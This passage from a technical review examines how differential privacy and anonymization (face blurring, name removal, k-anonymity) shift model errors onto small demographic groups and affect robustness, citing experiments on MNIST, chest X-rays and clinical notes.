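DP-SGD then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The 8s' push of 2.3 exceeds that only if they all push the same way. If the push is spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength in each is 0.23, well below the noise. The 2s' push, spread the same way, has a strength of 2.8 in each direction, which is still above the noise.

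The noise mostly cancels out over thousands of steps, so the network still learns about 8s, but slowly. Because it keeps getting them wrong, their gradients stay long and clipping keeps shortening them. In the private run, the average gradient length for the 8s reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the common digits.

Clipping and noise did the most harm when combined. With either one alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%. Longer training did not close the accuracy gap between common and rare digits. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget. The gap was at least 20 points at every privacy budget the researchers tried, compared with under three without differential privacy.

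### When the majority loses more

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found that the smaller group doesn't always lose more. They trained simple models on two sets of census records. Adult is an American dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and Dutch is a similar dataset from the Netherlands. They also made a version of the Dutch data with a third as many women as men:

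| Dataset | Group | Records | Accuracy without privacy | Points lost with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 7.4 |
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 2.8 |
| Dutch (ε = 2.66) | Men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 15.3 |
| Dutch (ε = 2.66) | Women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women (ε = 3.29) | Men | 30,000 | 83.4 | 8.6 |
| Dutch, fewer women (ε = 3.29) | Women | 10,000 | 70.6 | 24.0 |

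The Adult result is weaker than it looks. About 69% of the men and 89% of the women in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would have those accuracies. The private model scored 68.7% on men and 88.4% on women, so it had probably learned to make the same prediction for nearly everyone. If so, it missed almost all the high earners of both sexes, and men lost more accuracy only because more of them have high incomes. Similarly, a cancer classifier that calls every patient healthy is most accurate for the group with the lowest cancer rate.

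The Dutch results are harder to dismiss. When the data had equal numbers of men and women, differential privacy reduced accuracy three times as much for men as for women, although the non-private model had classified men more accurately. When Xu and colleagues removed two-thirds of the women, women lost almost three times as much accuracy as men. Group size therefore affected the loss, but it was not the only factor.

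They explain both results with a limit on how far the private gradient for group k can be from the true one in a single step:

error ≤ C / (bₖ · ε) + (1/bₖ) · Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)

Here C is the clipping limit, bₖ is the number of the group's examples in the batch, |gᵢ| is the length of each example's gradient, and ε is the privacy budget for that step. The derivation uses simpler noise than DP-SGD does.

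The first term comes from the noise and is larger for groups with few examples. The second is the average length that clipping removes, and it is larger for groups with long gradients, regardless of how many examples they have. In the Dutch data with equal numbers of men and women, the men's gradients were longer than the women's during private training.

Raising the clipping limit C reduces the error from clipping but increases the error from noise, so the best limit for one group can be a poor choice for another. A single limit for everyone tends to suit large groups that are easy to classify.

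### Shorter gradients or a wrong direction

Clipping changes both the length and the direction of the combined gradient. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues argue in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) that the change in direction causes most of the harm to disadvantaged groups.

The digits show how this can happen. Suppose the 2s push the weights due east with a strength of 84 and the 8s push them due north with a strength of 28. The combined push points about 18° north of east. After clipping, the strengths are 28 and 2.3, and the combined push points only about 5° north of east, so the weights move almost entirely in the direction that suits the 2s.

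A developer can compensate for shorter steps by raising the learning rate, and noise tends to cancel out over many steps. But the error in direction favours the same groups at every step, so it accumulates.

Esipova and colleagues tested this on digits with few 8s and no added noise. In one run, they gave each update its clipped length but kept its original direction, and the network recognized 93.5% of the 8s and 99.0% of the 2s. In the other, they kept the original length but used the clipped direction, and the network recognized 84.1% of the 8s and 96.8% of the 2s.

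This supports their argument, but the size of the effect depends on the setup. Clipping gradients also changes their direction, yet when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov clipped them without adding noise, the network still recognized 93% of the 8s. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared only when they also added noise.

### Changing how gradients are clipped

When a group is scarce in the training data, the usual remedy is to show its examples to the network more often. This is hard to combine with DP-SGD, because a patient's record that appears five times can change the model up to five times as much, so more noise is needed to hide its influence.

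Xu and colleagues instead gave each group its own clipping limit. At each training step, their method counts how many gradients in each group are longer than a basic limit, adds noise to the counts, and raises the limit for groups in which a large share are too long. It scales the noise added to the gradients by the highest limit, so every group gets at least the promised privacy protection, and groups with lower limits get more.

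They compared this method with ordinary DP-SGD and with a simpler remedy that gives each example a weight according to the size of its group. The figures are the points of accuracy lost on MNIST with 500 images of an 8, all at ε = 6.55:

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, clipping limit 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
| DP-SGD, clipping limit 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Weighting by group size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
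| Separate limit for each group | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

All four methods gave the same privacy guarantee, but the loss on the rare digit ranged from 4 to 68 points. The guarantee therefore does not make a 68-point loss necessary for a group of 500. Most of that loss came from how the researchers trained the network.

Weighting by group size made the losses equal by making the network worse at recognizing 2s, which would be a bad trade-off for a safety system. Separate limits for each group nearly closed the gap, but overall accuracy was half a point lower than with the best single limit. On the Dutch data with fewer women, separate limits cut the women's loss from 24.0 points to 4.4 and the men's from 8.6 to 2.8.

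The main drawback of separate limits is that they require a group label for each training example. For a rare disease, the diagnosis is already in the training data. For race or disability, the hospital would have to collect additional sensitive information about its patients to protect their privacy fairly. It would also have to know in advance which groups need help.

Global scaling avoids this by shrinking all gradients in the same proportion. If the longest gradient is 12 and the limit is 1, the software divides every gradient by 12. The gradient of an 8 might shrink from length 12 to 1, and that of a 2 from 3 to 0.25. The direction of the combined gradient stays the same. But the 2s in a batch now contribute a total of only 7, instead of 28 with ordinary clipping, while the noise stays the same, so the method can slow learning for everyone.

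Nobody can know the longest gradient without looking at private data, so the software has to work with an estimate. An existing version of the method discards any gradient longer than the estimate. Esipova and colleagues clip those gradients instead, because they often come from small groups, and adjust the estimate during training using noisy counts. They tested the methods on digits and on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell men from women and the smaller group was people wearing glasses. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs:

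| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| Separate limit for each group | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| Global scaling, long gradients discarded | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Global scaling, long gradients clipped | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

The privacy budget was ε = 5.90 for the digits and 2.49 for the faces. Their version of global scaling did best in every column, but it still lost 19 points on the 8s and 5 on people with glasses. Separate limits did much worse here than in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the network trained with them recognized 89% of the 8s. This suggests that the benefit of separate limits depends heavily on the other training settings.

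Teacher ensembles avoid clipping. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe the method, the developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label of each example in a public dataset, and the software adds noise to the vote counts. A "student" model then trains only on the public examples and their winning labels.

The vote is a problem for rare cases. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare disease, and trains 50 teachers. At most 20 teachers see a case, so at least 30 can't learn to recognize the disease, and the vote may never give the student a label for it. With fewer teachers, each would see more cases, but the same noise could more easily change the result of the vote. Mohammadi and colleagues report that teacher ensembles can work better than DP-SGD when the data are easy to split, but they give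 no results by patient group.

### Does careful tuning remove the gap?

Xu and colleagues repeated Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment with the same clipping limit, noise and batch size, but got 25% accuracy on the 8s instead of 77%. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference. Xu and colleagues used 0.01, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had chosen 0.05 because it worked best for the private model.

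When clipping shortens nearly every gradient, the size of an update depends on the learning rate multiplied by the clipping limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 5 should therefore have about the same effect as raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 5, accuracy on the 8s rose to 82%, close to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's result.

In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that some of the measured harm to minorities may come from badly chosen settings. They pointed out that earlier researchers had usually found good settings for an ordinary model and reused them with DP-SGD. When de Oliveira's team tuned the settings for the private model itself, privacy did not necessarily widen the gaps between groups.

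Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether this holds more widely. They used six datasets, including Adult, CelebA and a version of MNIST with few 8s, and a privacy budget of ε = 5. They tried all 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length, clipping limit and two other settings on the smaller datasets, and 150 at random on the larger ones.

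Tuning the private model did not reliably remove the gap, but it is worth doing because it could give a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reusing the ordinary model's settings. The researchers also tried many settings for Esipova and colleagues' version of global scaling and concluded that it may not be a robust solution.

Demelius and colleagues also question how much of a gap there was to remove in De Oliveira and colleagues' study. That study measured AUROC instead of accuracy, and before tuning, privacy had significantly widened the AUROC gap on only two of its five datasets. Demelius and colleagues found that the two measures can give different results. On the Adult dataset, privacy had a negative effect on the accuracy gap between men and women but not on the AUROC gap. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, a clinic should also compare each group's miss rate.

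Tuning also uses privacy budget, because each trial run learns from the private records. Simply adding the budgets of 384 runs at ε = 5 gives a total of ε = 1,920. More careful accounting gives a far smaller total, but tuning still uses some of the budget. A hospital could avoid this by choosing the settings on a public dataset that resembles its own, though the best settings for one may not be the best for the other.

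### Pretraining

Pretraining should improve accuracy for small groups as well as average accuracy. A pretrained network makes smaller errors, so its gradients are shorter and clipping removes less of them.

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) used differential privacy to adapt large pretrained models to four datasets, two of them medical. Accuracy was within a few percent of the best non-private results, and the private medical classifiers had no larger performance gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones.

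But pretraining isn't enough on its own. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started their face and animal classifiers from ImageNet weights, and small groups still lost more accuracy. They used older and smaller networks, which may explain why their result differed.

The chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared several starting points directly. They scored each classifier separately for men, for women, and for patients under 40, from 40 to 69, and 70 or older. In the table, the worst group is whichever of these five had the lowest AUROC, and the age gap is the difference between the best and worst age bands. All figures are averages over the five collections:

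| Starting weights | AUROC lost at ε ≤ 1, all patients | AUROC lost at ε ≤ 1, worst group | Age gap, no privacy | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 | Worst group's AUROC, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet | 17.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 61.3 |
| DINOv3 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 78.2 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 7.3 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 69.7 |

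The worst-off group lost 0.8 points more than patients as a whole with ordinary chest X-ray weights, and 3.1 points more with DINOv3 weights. Matching the pretraining images to the task therefore seems to protect both average performance and the worst-off group's performance, although differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

Ranking the classifiers by age gap alone would put them in the wrong order. The classifier trained from random weights had the smallest age gap under differential privacy, but only because it was close to guessing for everyone. When training started from ImageNet weights, the gap narrowed slightly while the worst group lost almost 18 points. Hospitals should check the worst group's score as well as the gap.

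Private pretraining protects the patients in the Boston collection, but it lowers performance here too. The worst group's AUROC at the new hospital is 8.5 points lower than with ordinary chest X-ray weights, and AUROC for patients as a whole is 4.9 points lower.

At ε ≤ 1, patients aged 70 or older fared worst in 20 of the 25 combinations of collection and starting weights. They are not always a minority. The German collection comes mainly from intensive care, and its patients' median age is 68. Older patients' X-rays may be harder to read, which would fit Xu and colleagues' explanation that difficulty can matter as much as group size.

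Differences between the sexes were small under private training, averaging 0.5 to 1.9 points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a large chest X-ray collection, in which private training largely did not widen gaps by age or sex.

### Groups that nobody has tested

These results don't cover race, because the X-ray lists the researchers used did not record it. The Vietnamese collection gives the patient's age for only 4,234 of its 18,000 X-rays, so its scores by age are based on a small part of the data. The researchers also did not calculate scores for combined groups such as women over 70.

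Of the 74 medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly examined how differential privacy affected different groups of patients. Three of the five came from Tayebi Arasteh's group, which also took part in the review. Two covered chest X-rays, and the others covered chest CT, speech recordings and synthetic health records. All five looked at age and sex, but only the chest CT study looked at race.

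The studies' results vary with the type of data. In the speech study, which classified neurological disorders, differential privacy harmed some age groups more than others. Few of the studies compared several privacy budgets, so it is unclear whether the gaps grow steadily as protection gets stronger. According to the review, medical researchers have hardly tried methods designed to reduce such gaps, so there is little evidence on whether separate clipping limits or global scaling would help real patients.

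## Who bears the errors when faces, names or group labels are removed?

Blurring faces and masking names can shift errors onto particular groups, even though neither adds noise to training. The software that finds faces or names may overlook some people more often than others, and artificial replacements may resemble the majority more than the people they replace did. A hospital that deletes race, sex and age from its records can't check whether its model fails one group more than another.

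### Faces the software overlooks

Most tools that hide faces have to find them first. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of hiding faces on collections of portraits, including one with 2,500 photographs for each of eight combinations of race and sex. DeepPrivacy and DeepPrivacy2 processed every photograph. CIAGAN, one of the weaker generators in Klomp and colleagues' test, processed 85%, and Fawkes, which makes tiny pixel changes to confuse face recognition, processed 72%. Both failed especially often on Asian women and Black men.

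The face detectors built into the two tools, which the researchers blame, explain only part of the pattern. CIAGAN uses Dlib, which was worse at finding men, particularly Black men. But Fawkes uses MTCNN, which found nearly every face in every group when the researchers ran it separately.

Even when the tools worked, they protected some groups less than others. Under most anonymization methods, ArcFace, a face-recognition program, could match Black men's hidden faces to the originals more easily than those of other groups. With Face++, a commercial program, white people's faces tended to be the easiest to match. Which group is least protected therefore depends partly on the attacker's software.

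Portraits are easier to process than street footage, which is often dark or blurred. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three commercial and three academic detectors on 66,662 images, each degraded in 75 ways (15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, at five strengths). The detectors were less reliable for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or stood in dim light. The commercial detectors were generally no fairer than the academic ones.

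An earlier version, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), found that errors were about 25% more likely for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin in one dataset, and about 25% more likely for the two oldest age groups than for the two youngest in another. Poor lighting made errors 60% more likely. Both versions counted an error when the detector's output on the damaged image differed from its output on the clean one. They did not count faces missed in both images, so the real gaps could be larger.

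Tests on easy photographs can hide such gaps. The face detector used for the pool of 12.8 billion captioned web images found the central face in every image of FairFace, a labelled set, whatever the person's group. But *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) describes FairFace's images as tightly cropped pictures of single faces. The same detector missed some faces in ordinary web images, and its perfect FairFace score can't show which group's faces it would miss more often in those harder images.

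A person whom anonymization misses remains recognizable in a supposedly anonymized dataset, and the miss also changes what a model learns, sometimes in that person's favour. For example, if a tool blurs the faces of 95% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 75% of darker-skinned ones, a detector trained on the images learns from real faces for 5% of the first group and 25% of the second. If it learns to look for blur, it may be better at finding darker-skinned people on a real street, where faces aren't blurred, even though their privacy is worse. Hukkelås and Lindseth's detector probably found small people in the same way.

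A classifier could make a different kind of error. If most of the visible faces in its training images are dark-skinned, a visible face becomes a clue to skin colour, and the classifier may associate visible faces with whatever label is more common among dark-skinned people.

### Names the software overlooks

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested de-identification tools on notes that were identical except for the names. The study filled each of 100 hospital discharge records with names from 16 sets, ten times per set, which produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. The sets differed in sex, race, how common the names were and the decade in which they were popular.

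They ran nine tools on these notes, then GPT-4. To compare racial groups, they used moderately common names associated with white, Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans. In the table, the race gap is the average distance between one group's score and the score for all four together. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Names found | Removals that were really names | Race gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
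| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.1 |
| FLAIR | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0.6 |
| Microsoft's medical service | 96.0% | 66.4% | 2.3 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 94.6% | 4.5 |
| Amazon's medical service | 92.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 22.7% | 0.0 |
| spaCy | 62.9% | 91.7% | 1.3 |

NeuroNER and FLAIR had almost the same overall accuracy, but NeuroNER's race gap was more than seven times as large. Its score for Asian names was 8.9 points below the average of the four groups. Philter treated all four groups alike, but more than three-quarters of what it removed was not a name. FLAIR and GPT-4 found nearly all names without a large race gap or removing much other text.

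On average, the tools found rare names associated with white people more often than more common Asian names. Double meanings don't seem to fully explain this gap. First names with a second meaning, such as the Asian names "An" and "Long", which are also English words, were the hardest to find. But the differences between groups remained when Xiao and colleagues gave the white, Black and Asian groups only names of this kind.

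A gap of 12 points matters more than it seems, because one missed name can expose a whole note. Each note in this test mentioned names about seven times. Suppose a tool finds 97% of mentions for one group and 85% for another. If it misses each mention independently, at least one mention remains in 19% of the first group's notes and 68% of the second group's. In practice a tool often misses the same name repeatedly, which lowers both figures but doesn't remove the difference.

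Newer tools still leave names behind. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested software that hides names and race in criminal case files so that prosecutors can decide on charges without knowing a person's race. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, Presidio in 71.3%, and a tool that used GPT-5.4 in 22.8%. These figures are not broken down by group.

Missed names also make the training text uneven across groups. If a tool replaces names like "Emily Smith" with [NAME] but misses names like "Xin Ngo", the real names left in patient notes mostly belong to Asian patients. A model trained on those notes could then associate the presence of a real name with any diagnosis that is more common among Asian patients.

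### Substitute names from one culture

Replacing names with other names avoids tags but requires a source of substitutes. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, filled the gaps in MIMIC-III notes with Faker, a free program that invents names, addresses, phone numbers and other details. Faker's output looks American by default. A BERT model trained on 1,000 of these notes found 99% of the identifying details in similar notes.

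The researchers then put details from other cultures into the test notes, which were still in English. The model found 83% of the French details, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% of the Spanish and 75% of the Bengali. After they trained it on details from all these cultures and several English-speaking countries, it found over 99% for every culture. When they left the culture they were testing out of training, it still found at least 98%, so a varied list of substitutes helped even patients whose culture was missing from it.

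Part of the original drop may come from unfamiliar addresses and phone numbers, since the scores cover every kind of identifying detail. Xiao and colleagues' experiment isolates names. They retrained spaCy and NeuroNER on clinical notes filled either with very popular American names, which are mostly associated with white people, or with a mixture from their 16 sets. They tested both on names that neither had seen during the retraining:

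| Tool | Names in the retraining notes | Names found | Race gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | No retraining | 62.3% | 2.7 |
| spaCy | Popular | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| spaCy | Mixed | 95.0% | 2.4 |
| NeuroNER | No retraining | 95.3% | 4.4 |
| NeuroNER | Popular | 86.5% | 6.5 |
| NeuroNER | Mixed | 97.8% | 1.9 |

Popular names widened the race gap for both tools, even though spaCy became better at finding names overall. Mixed names gave the best overall score and the smallest gap, so a hospital that substitutes names has little reason to rely on a default list.

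Both studies trained tools to find identifiers, a task that depends heavily on names. A model that predicts sepsis should lose much less performance, but no published study appears to have checked this by patient group.

### Artificial faces that drift

Face generators such as DeepPrivacy replace a face without access to the original, so they must infer the person's age, sex and skin colour from what remains, such as the neck and hair. Where those clues are weak, they are likely to generate the traits most common in their training images.

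Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues ran a program that estimates race, sex and age on portraits before and after CIAGAN, DeepPrivacy and DeepPrivacy2 replaced the faces. The race estimate stayed the same in only about half of the pairs, and the sex estimate in 77% to 84%. The race estimate changed most often for Black people and least often for white women.

This would be expected if artificial faces tend to look more like the majority group, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the scores show how often the estimated race changed, not which group it changed to. The program also makes mistakes, and in the collection with the poorest images the estimated race stayed the same in only about 30% of pairs.

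General-purpose image generators have a stronger skew. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) prompted eight of them for neutral faces and compared the results with real population figures. In six models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Excluding the most skewed model, between 23% and 74% of each model's faces would have to change racial group to match the real population. The models generated these faces from text prompts, with no neck, hair or body to match. Using such a model to fill a hole in a street photograph, as Klemp and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 2, would probably produce less skew, but it could still turn children and old people into young adults.

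A developer could reduce the drift by giving the generator the original person's age, sex and skin colour. But the new face would then reveal those details, which could help someone recognize, for example, the only elderly Black woman on a village street.

### What lost variety does to a detector

If replacement makes some groups rarer in the training images, a detector may become worse at finding them. Moussi and colleagues tested this indirectly. One person labelled the faces in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE by apparent sex and as Asian, Black, Indian or white. About 71% of them appeared to be white. The researchers trained a YOLOv5 face detector on images of all the groups, then repeated the training with one group left out and the same number of images.

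They tested every detector on the same images, which included all four groups. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the four groups' scores, so a larger number means less equal treatment:

| Group left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 2.5 |
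| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 3.3 |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.1 |

When the detector trained on every group, the spread in detection rates across groups was 2.4 points, and Black faces were already the hardest to detect. Leaving out Black faces raised the spread more than leaving out Asian or Indian faces did, and the loss fell on Black faces. Leaving a group out doesn't always hurt detection of that group, since the detector found 92% of Asian faces and 92% of Indian faces when each group was missing from its training data. No run left out white faces.

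The test by sex shows that the spread can shrink because detection gets worse for one group. When the researchers left out women, the difference between the sexes shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4, but only because the detector found fewer women (74.5% instead of 76.0%) while men's score hardly changed. Leaving out men widened the difference to 7.7 points.

This experiment removed whole groups and kept the remaining faces real, whereas a face generator would remove some of a group's faces and add artificial ones. The differences for Black faces are two or three points, averaged over three runs. The researchers also removed images with tiny, very blurred or mostly hidden faces, which most closely resemble street footage.

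No published study appears to have trained a detector on anonymized images and reported its errors on original images by skin tone or age. The Zenseact, Cityscapes and BDD100K experiments give scores only for pedestrians as a whole, so their finding that hiding faces barely lowers scores may not hold for every group. A breakdown by group should now be fairly easy to produce for face detectors, because Klomp and colleagues have trained detectors on anonymized copies of WIDER FACE, and Moussi and colleagues have labelled more than half of that dataset's images by group. Someone could rerun the training and score each group separately, provided that the training and test images don't overlap.

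### Auditing without group labels

Anonymization often coarsens or deletes details that auditors need. A common method for tables, k-anonymity, makes details such as age and postcode less exact until each person shares them with at least k − 1 others. If only four patients are over 90 and k is 10, a hospital may have to put them in a band called "70 and over". Errors on those four patients would then raise the error rate of the whole band only slightly.

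*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) found that k-anonymity and two related methods can worsen measures of fairness between groups by up to 10,000 times. The harm may be smaller than that figure suggests, because if the measure is a difference between two groups' rates, it can't exceed 100 percentage points, and a 10,000-fold increase must have started at 0.01 points or less. The study also found that similar people tended to get more similar predictions, largely because coarsening had made their records more alike.

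A model can still use race after race is deleted from its training data. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which models trained on clinical notes with no mention of race still inferred it from other information. Redaction software can also miss some of the information it is meant to remove. The first version of the tool in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* leaked race-related information in 30.0% of cases. The model may therefore still treat racial groups differently after the hospital has lost the labels it needs to detect this.

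The simplest solution is to leave the training data unlabelled and collect labels only for a small test set, with people's consent. Casual Conversations, one of the datasets that Dooley and colleagues used, consists of videos of actors who agreed to take part and stated their own age and gender. Raters scored their skin type and the lighting. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that the licences of its successor and of another dataset, FACET, forbid developers to train models on them. This restriction does not prevent developers from using the datasets for audits.

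A small test set still needs enough people to compare groups. An auditor needs about 200 real cases in each group for an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%, and about 700 to tell 10% from 15%. The people should also resemble those the model will be used on, so videos of actors can't replace footage of pedestrians at dusk.

For text, an auditor can use Xiao and colleagues' method of putting names associated with different groups into the same note. If the model's prediction changes, the name caused the change. This test doesn't require patients' group labels, but it can only reveal differences that names cause.

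Another option is to estimate the labels. Matias and colleagues trained a classifier called SkinToneNet on 42,313 face images to estimate skin tone on a ten-step scale. Its estimate was within one step of the human label about 90% of the time. Two human annotators agreed about as often, coming within one step of each other for 88% of faces and choosing the same step for 38.8%. The researchers used the classifier to show that darker skin is rare in popular face datasets, including CelebA.

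Group labels estimated by a classifier are less reliable for measuring errors, especially in small groups. Suppose 5% of pedestrians belong to a minority, and the detector misses 20% of them but only 10% of everyone else. If the classifier assigns one person in ten to the wrong group, about two-thirds of the people it labels as the minority actually belong to the majority. The minority's measured miss rate falls to about 13%, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to about three. The classifier also needs the original face, so the developer must run it before anonymization, on people who may not have agreed to it. European law restricts the use of such sensitive data for bias checks.

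Secure computation lets organizations count errors by group without anyone seeing a person's label. Suppose each patient in a test writes 1 for belonging to a minority or 0 for not belonging. The calculation could work like this:

1. The patient's device splits the answer into three random numbers that add up to it. For example, 1 could become 734, −212 and −521.
2. It sends one number to each of three independent organizations. One number alone reveals nothing about the answer.
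3. The hospital tells all three organizations which sick patients its model missed.
4. Each organization adds up its numbers for the missed patients and publishes only the total.
5. The three totals add up to the number of missed patients from the minority.

Repeating the last two steps for all sick patients gives the number of sick patients in the minority, and dividing the number missed by this total gives the minority's miss rate. Real systems make the random numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that their size reveals nothing. The method fails if all three organizations pool their numbers. It also can't correct false answers or enlarge a small group. If the minority has only two sick patients and the result shows that the model missed both, anyone who knows that one of them belongs to the minority learns that the model missed that person. The organizations should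 withhold results for very small groups or add noise to them.

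## Do protected models fail more often in unfamiliar conditions?

Most of the scores so far come from test data that resemble the training data. In use, a model also encounters conditions that its developers did not train it for, and its robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy in those conditions. The place or equipment may change, as when a Spanish hospital uses a classifier trained on Vietnamese X-rays. Fog or sensor noise may corrupt a car's camera images. Someone may also alter an input on purpose, changing an X-ray too slightly for a doctor to notice but enough to make the classifier label a sick patient healthy.

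### A hospital the classifier has never seen

In their study of chest X-ray classifiers with different starting weights, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested each classifier at an unfamiliar hospital. They set aside one of their five X-ray collections, trained on the other four together and measured AUROC on the one they had set aside. They did this for every collection, with and without differential privacy. The table compares the results with those of classifiers trained and tested on the same collection, averaged over the five:

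| Starting weights | Same collection, no privacy | New collection, no privacy | Same collection, ε ≤ 1 | New collection, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 78.5 | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 84.4 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 70.6 |

For classifiers starting from ordinary chest X-ray weights, AUROC fell by 6.8 points on a new collection without differential privacy and by 5.6 points with it. Differential privacy therefore did not increase the drop at a new hospital, but the private classifier still scored 3.8 points below the non-private one there. With ImageNet weights, that gap was 15.6 points. The comparison between familiar and new collections is slightly uneven, because the classifiers tested on a new collection had trained on four collections instead of one.

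The private classifiers did poorly in one case that the averages don't show. When the researchers held out the German collection, the private classifier with chest X-ray weights scored 66.2, compared with 83.5 when it had trained on German X-rays. The classifier with ImageNet weights did slightly better, at 67.4. The chest X-ray weights came from Boston emergency-department patients, while the German collection is mostly intensive-care patients. Pretraining on the right kind of image may not be enough if the patients are very different. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical analysis of a small, idealized network, where pretraining helps private training less as the features of the pretraining and private datasets diverge.

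An earlier study by an overlapping team reached the more optimistic conclusion that privacy has almost no effect on performance at new hospitals. In *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023) trained on one collection at a time and tested on each of the others. The average AUROC was about 77.4 without privacy and 76.8 at ε ≈ 1, and they found no significant difference at any of the five test hospitals. However, the private classifier scored lower in 11 of the 20 pairings of training and test collections and higher in six. Each test hospital had only four pairings, so a one-point loss could easily go undetected.

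The private classifiers in the two studies did about equally well at new hospitals (76.8 and 76.5), but the non-private ones improved from 77.4 to 80.3 when they trained on four collections together. Private training may have gained less from the extra data because it used up its privacy budget quickly. The runs at ε ≤ 1 on the combined collections lasted one to ten passes through the data. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different networks.

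The evidence from hospital records is inconclusive. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) tested whether models trained on MIMIC-III lost more performance as the test records became less like the training records. With strong privacy, this link was weaker for predicting deaths and stronger for predicting long stays, but no correlation was statistically significant.

### Fog, frost and noise

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested corrupted inputs with MNIST-C, a version of the handwritten digits that applies 31 kinds of damage. They trained the same small network with and without DP-SGD, at a privacy budget below ε = 5. These are some of the accuracies:

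| Test images | No privacy | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99.1 | 96.5 |
| Shot noise (random specks, as from a sensor in low light) | 98.1 | 95.1 |
| Motion blur | 95.9 | 85.9 |
| Snow | 96.3 | 58.2 |
| Frost | 94.1 | 30.6 |
| Fog | 91.6 | 27.0 |
| Increased brightness | 96.7 | 27.6 |
| Average over all kinds of damage | 90.7 | 74.7 |

The private network scored 2.6 points lower than the ordinary one on undamaged digits and 64.6 points lower in fog. A developer who tested only on undamaged digits might accept the smaller loss. Shot noise, however, hurt the private network no more than the ordinary one.

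Tursynbek and colleagues point out that brightness, fog and frost look alike. All three lighten the black background behind the white digits, so the private network may have come to depend on a dark background. The results on digits with black and white swapped fit this explanation. The private network scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing, while the ordinary network scored 37.3%.

These figures should not be applied directly to a car's camera. The digit images are tiny, the network was trained from scratch, and the researchers used the same learning rate for both kinds of training. A network pretrained on images that include fog might lose much less accuracy. But the experiment shows that accuracy on clean images can be a poor guide to how much privacy protection reduces accuracy in bad weather.

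### Inputs altered on purpose

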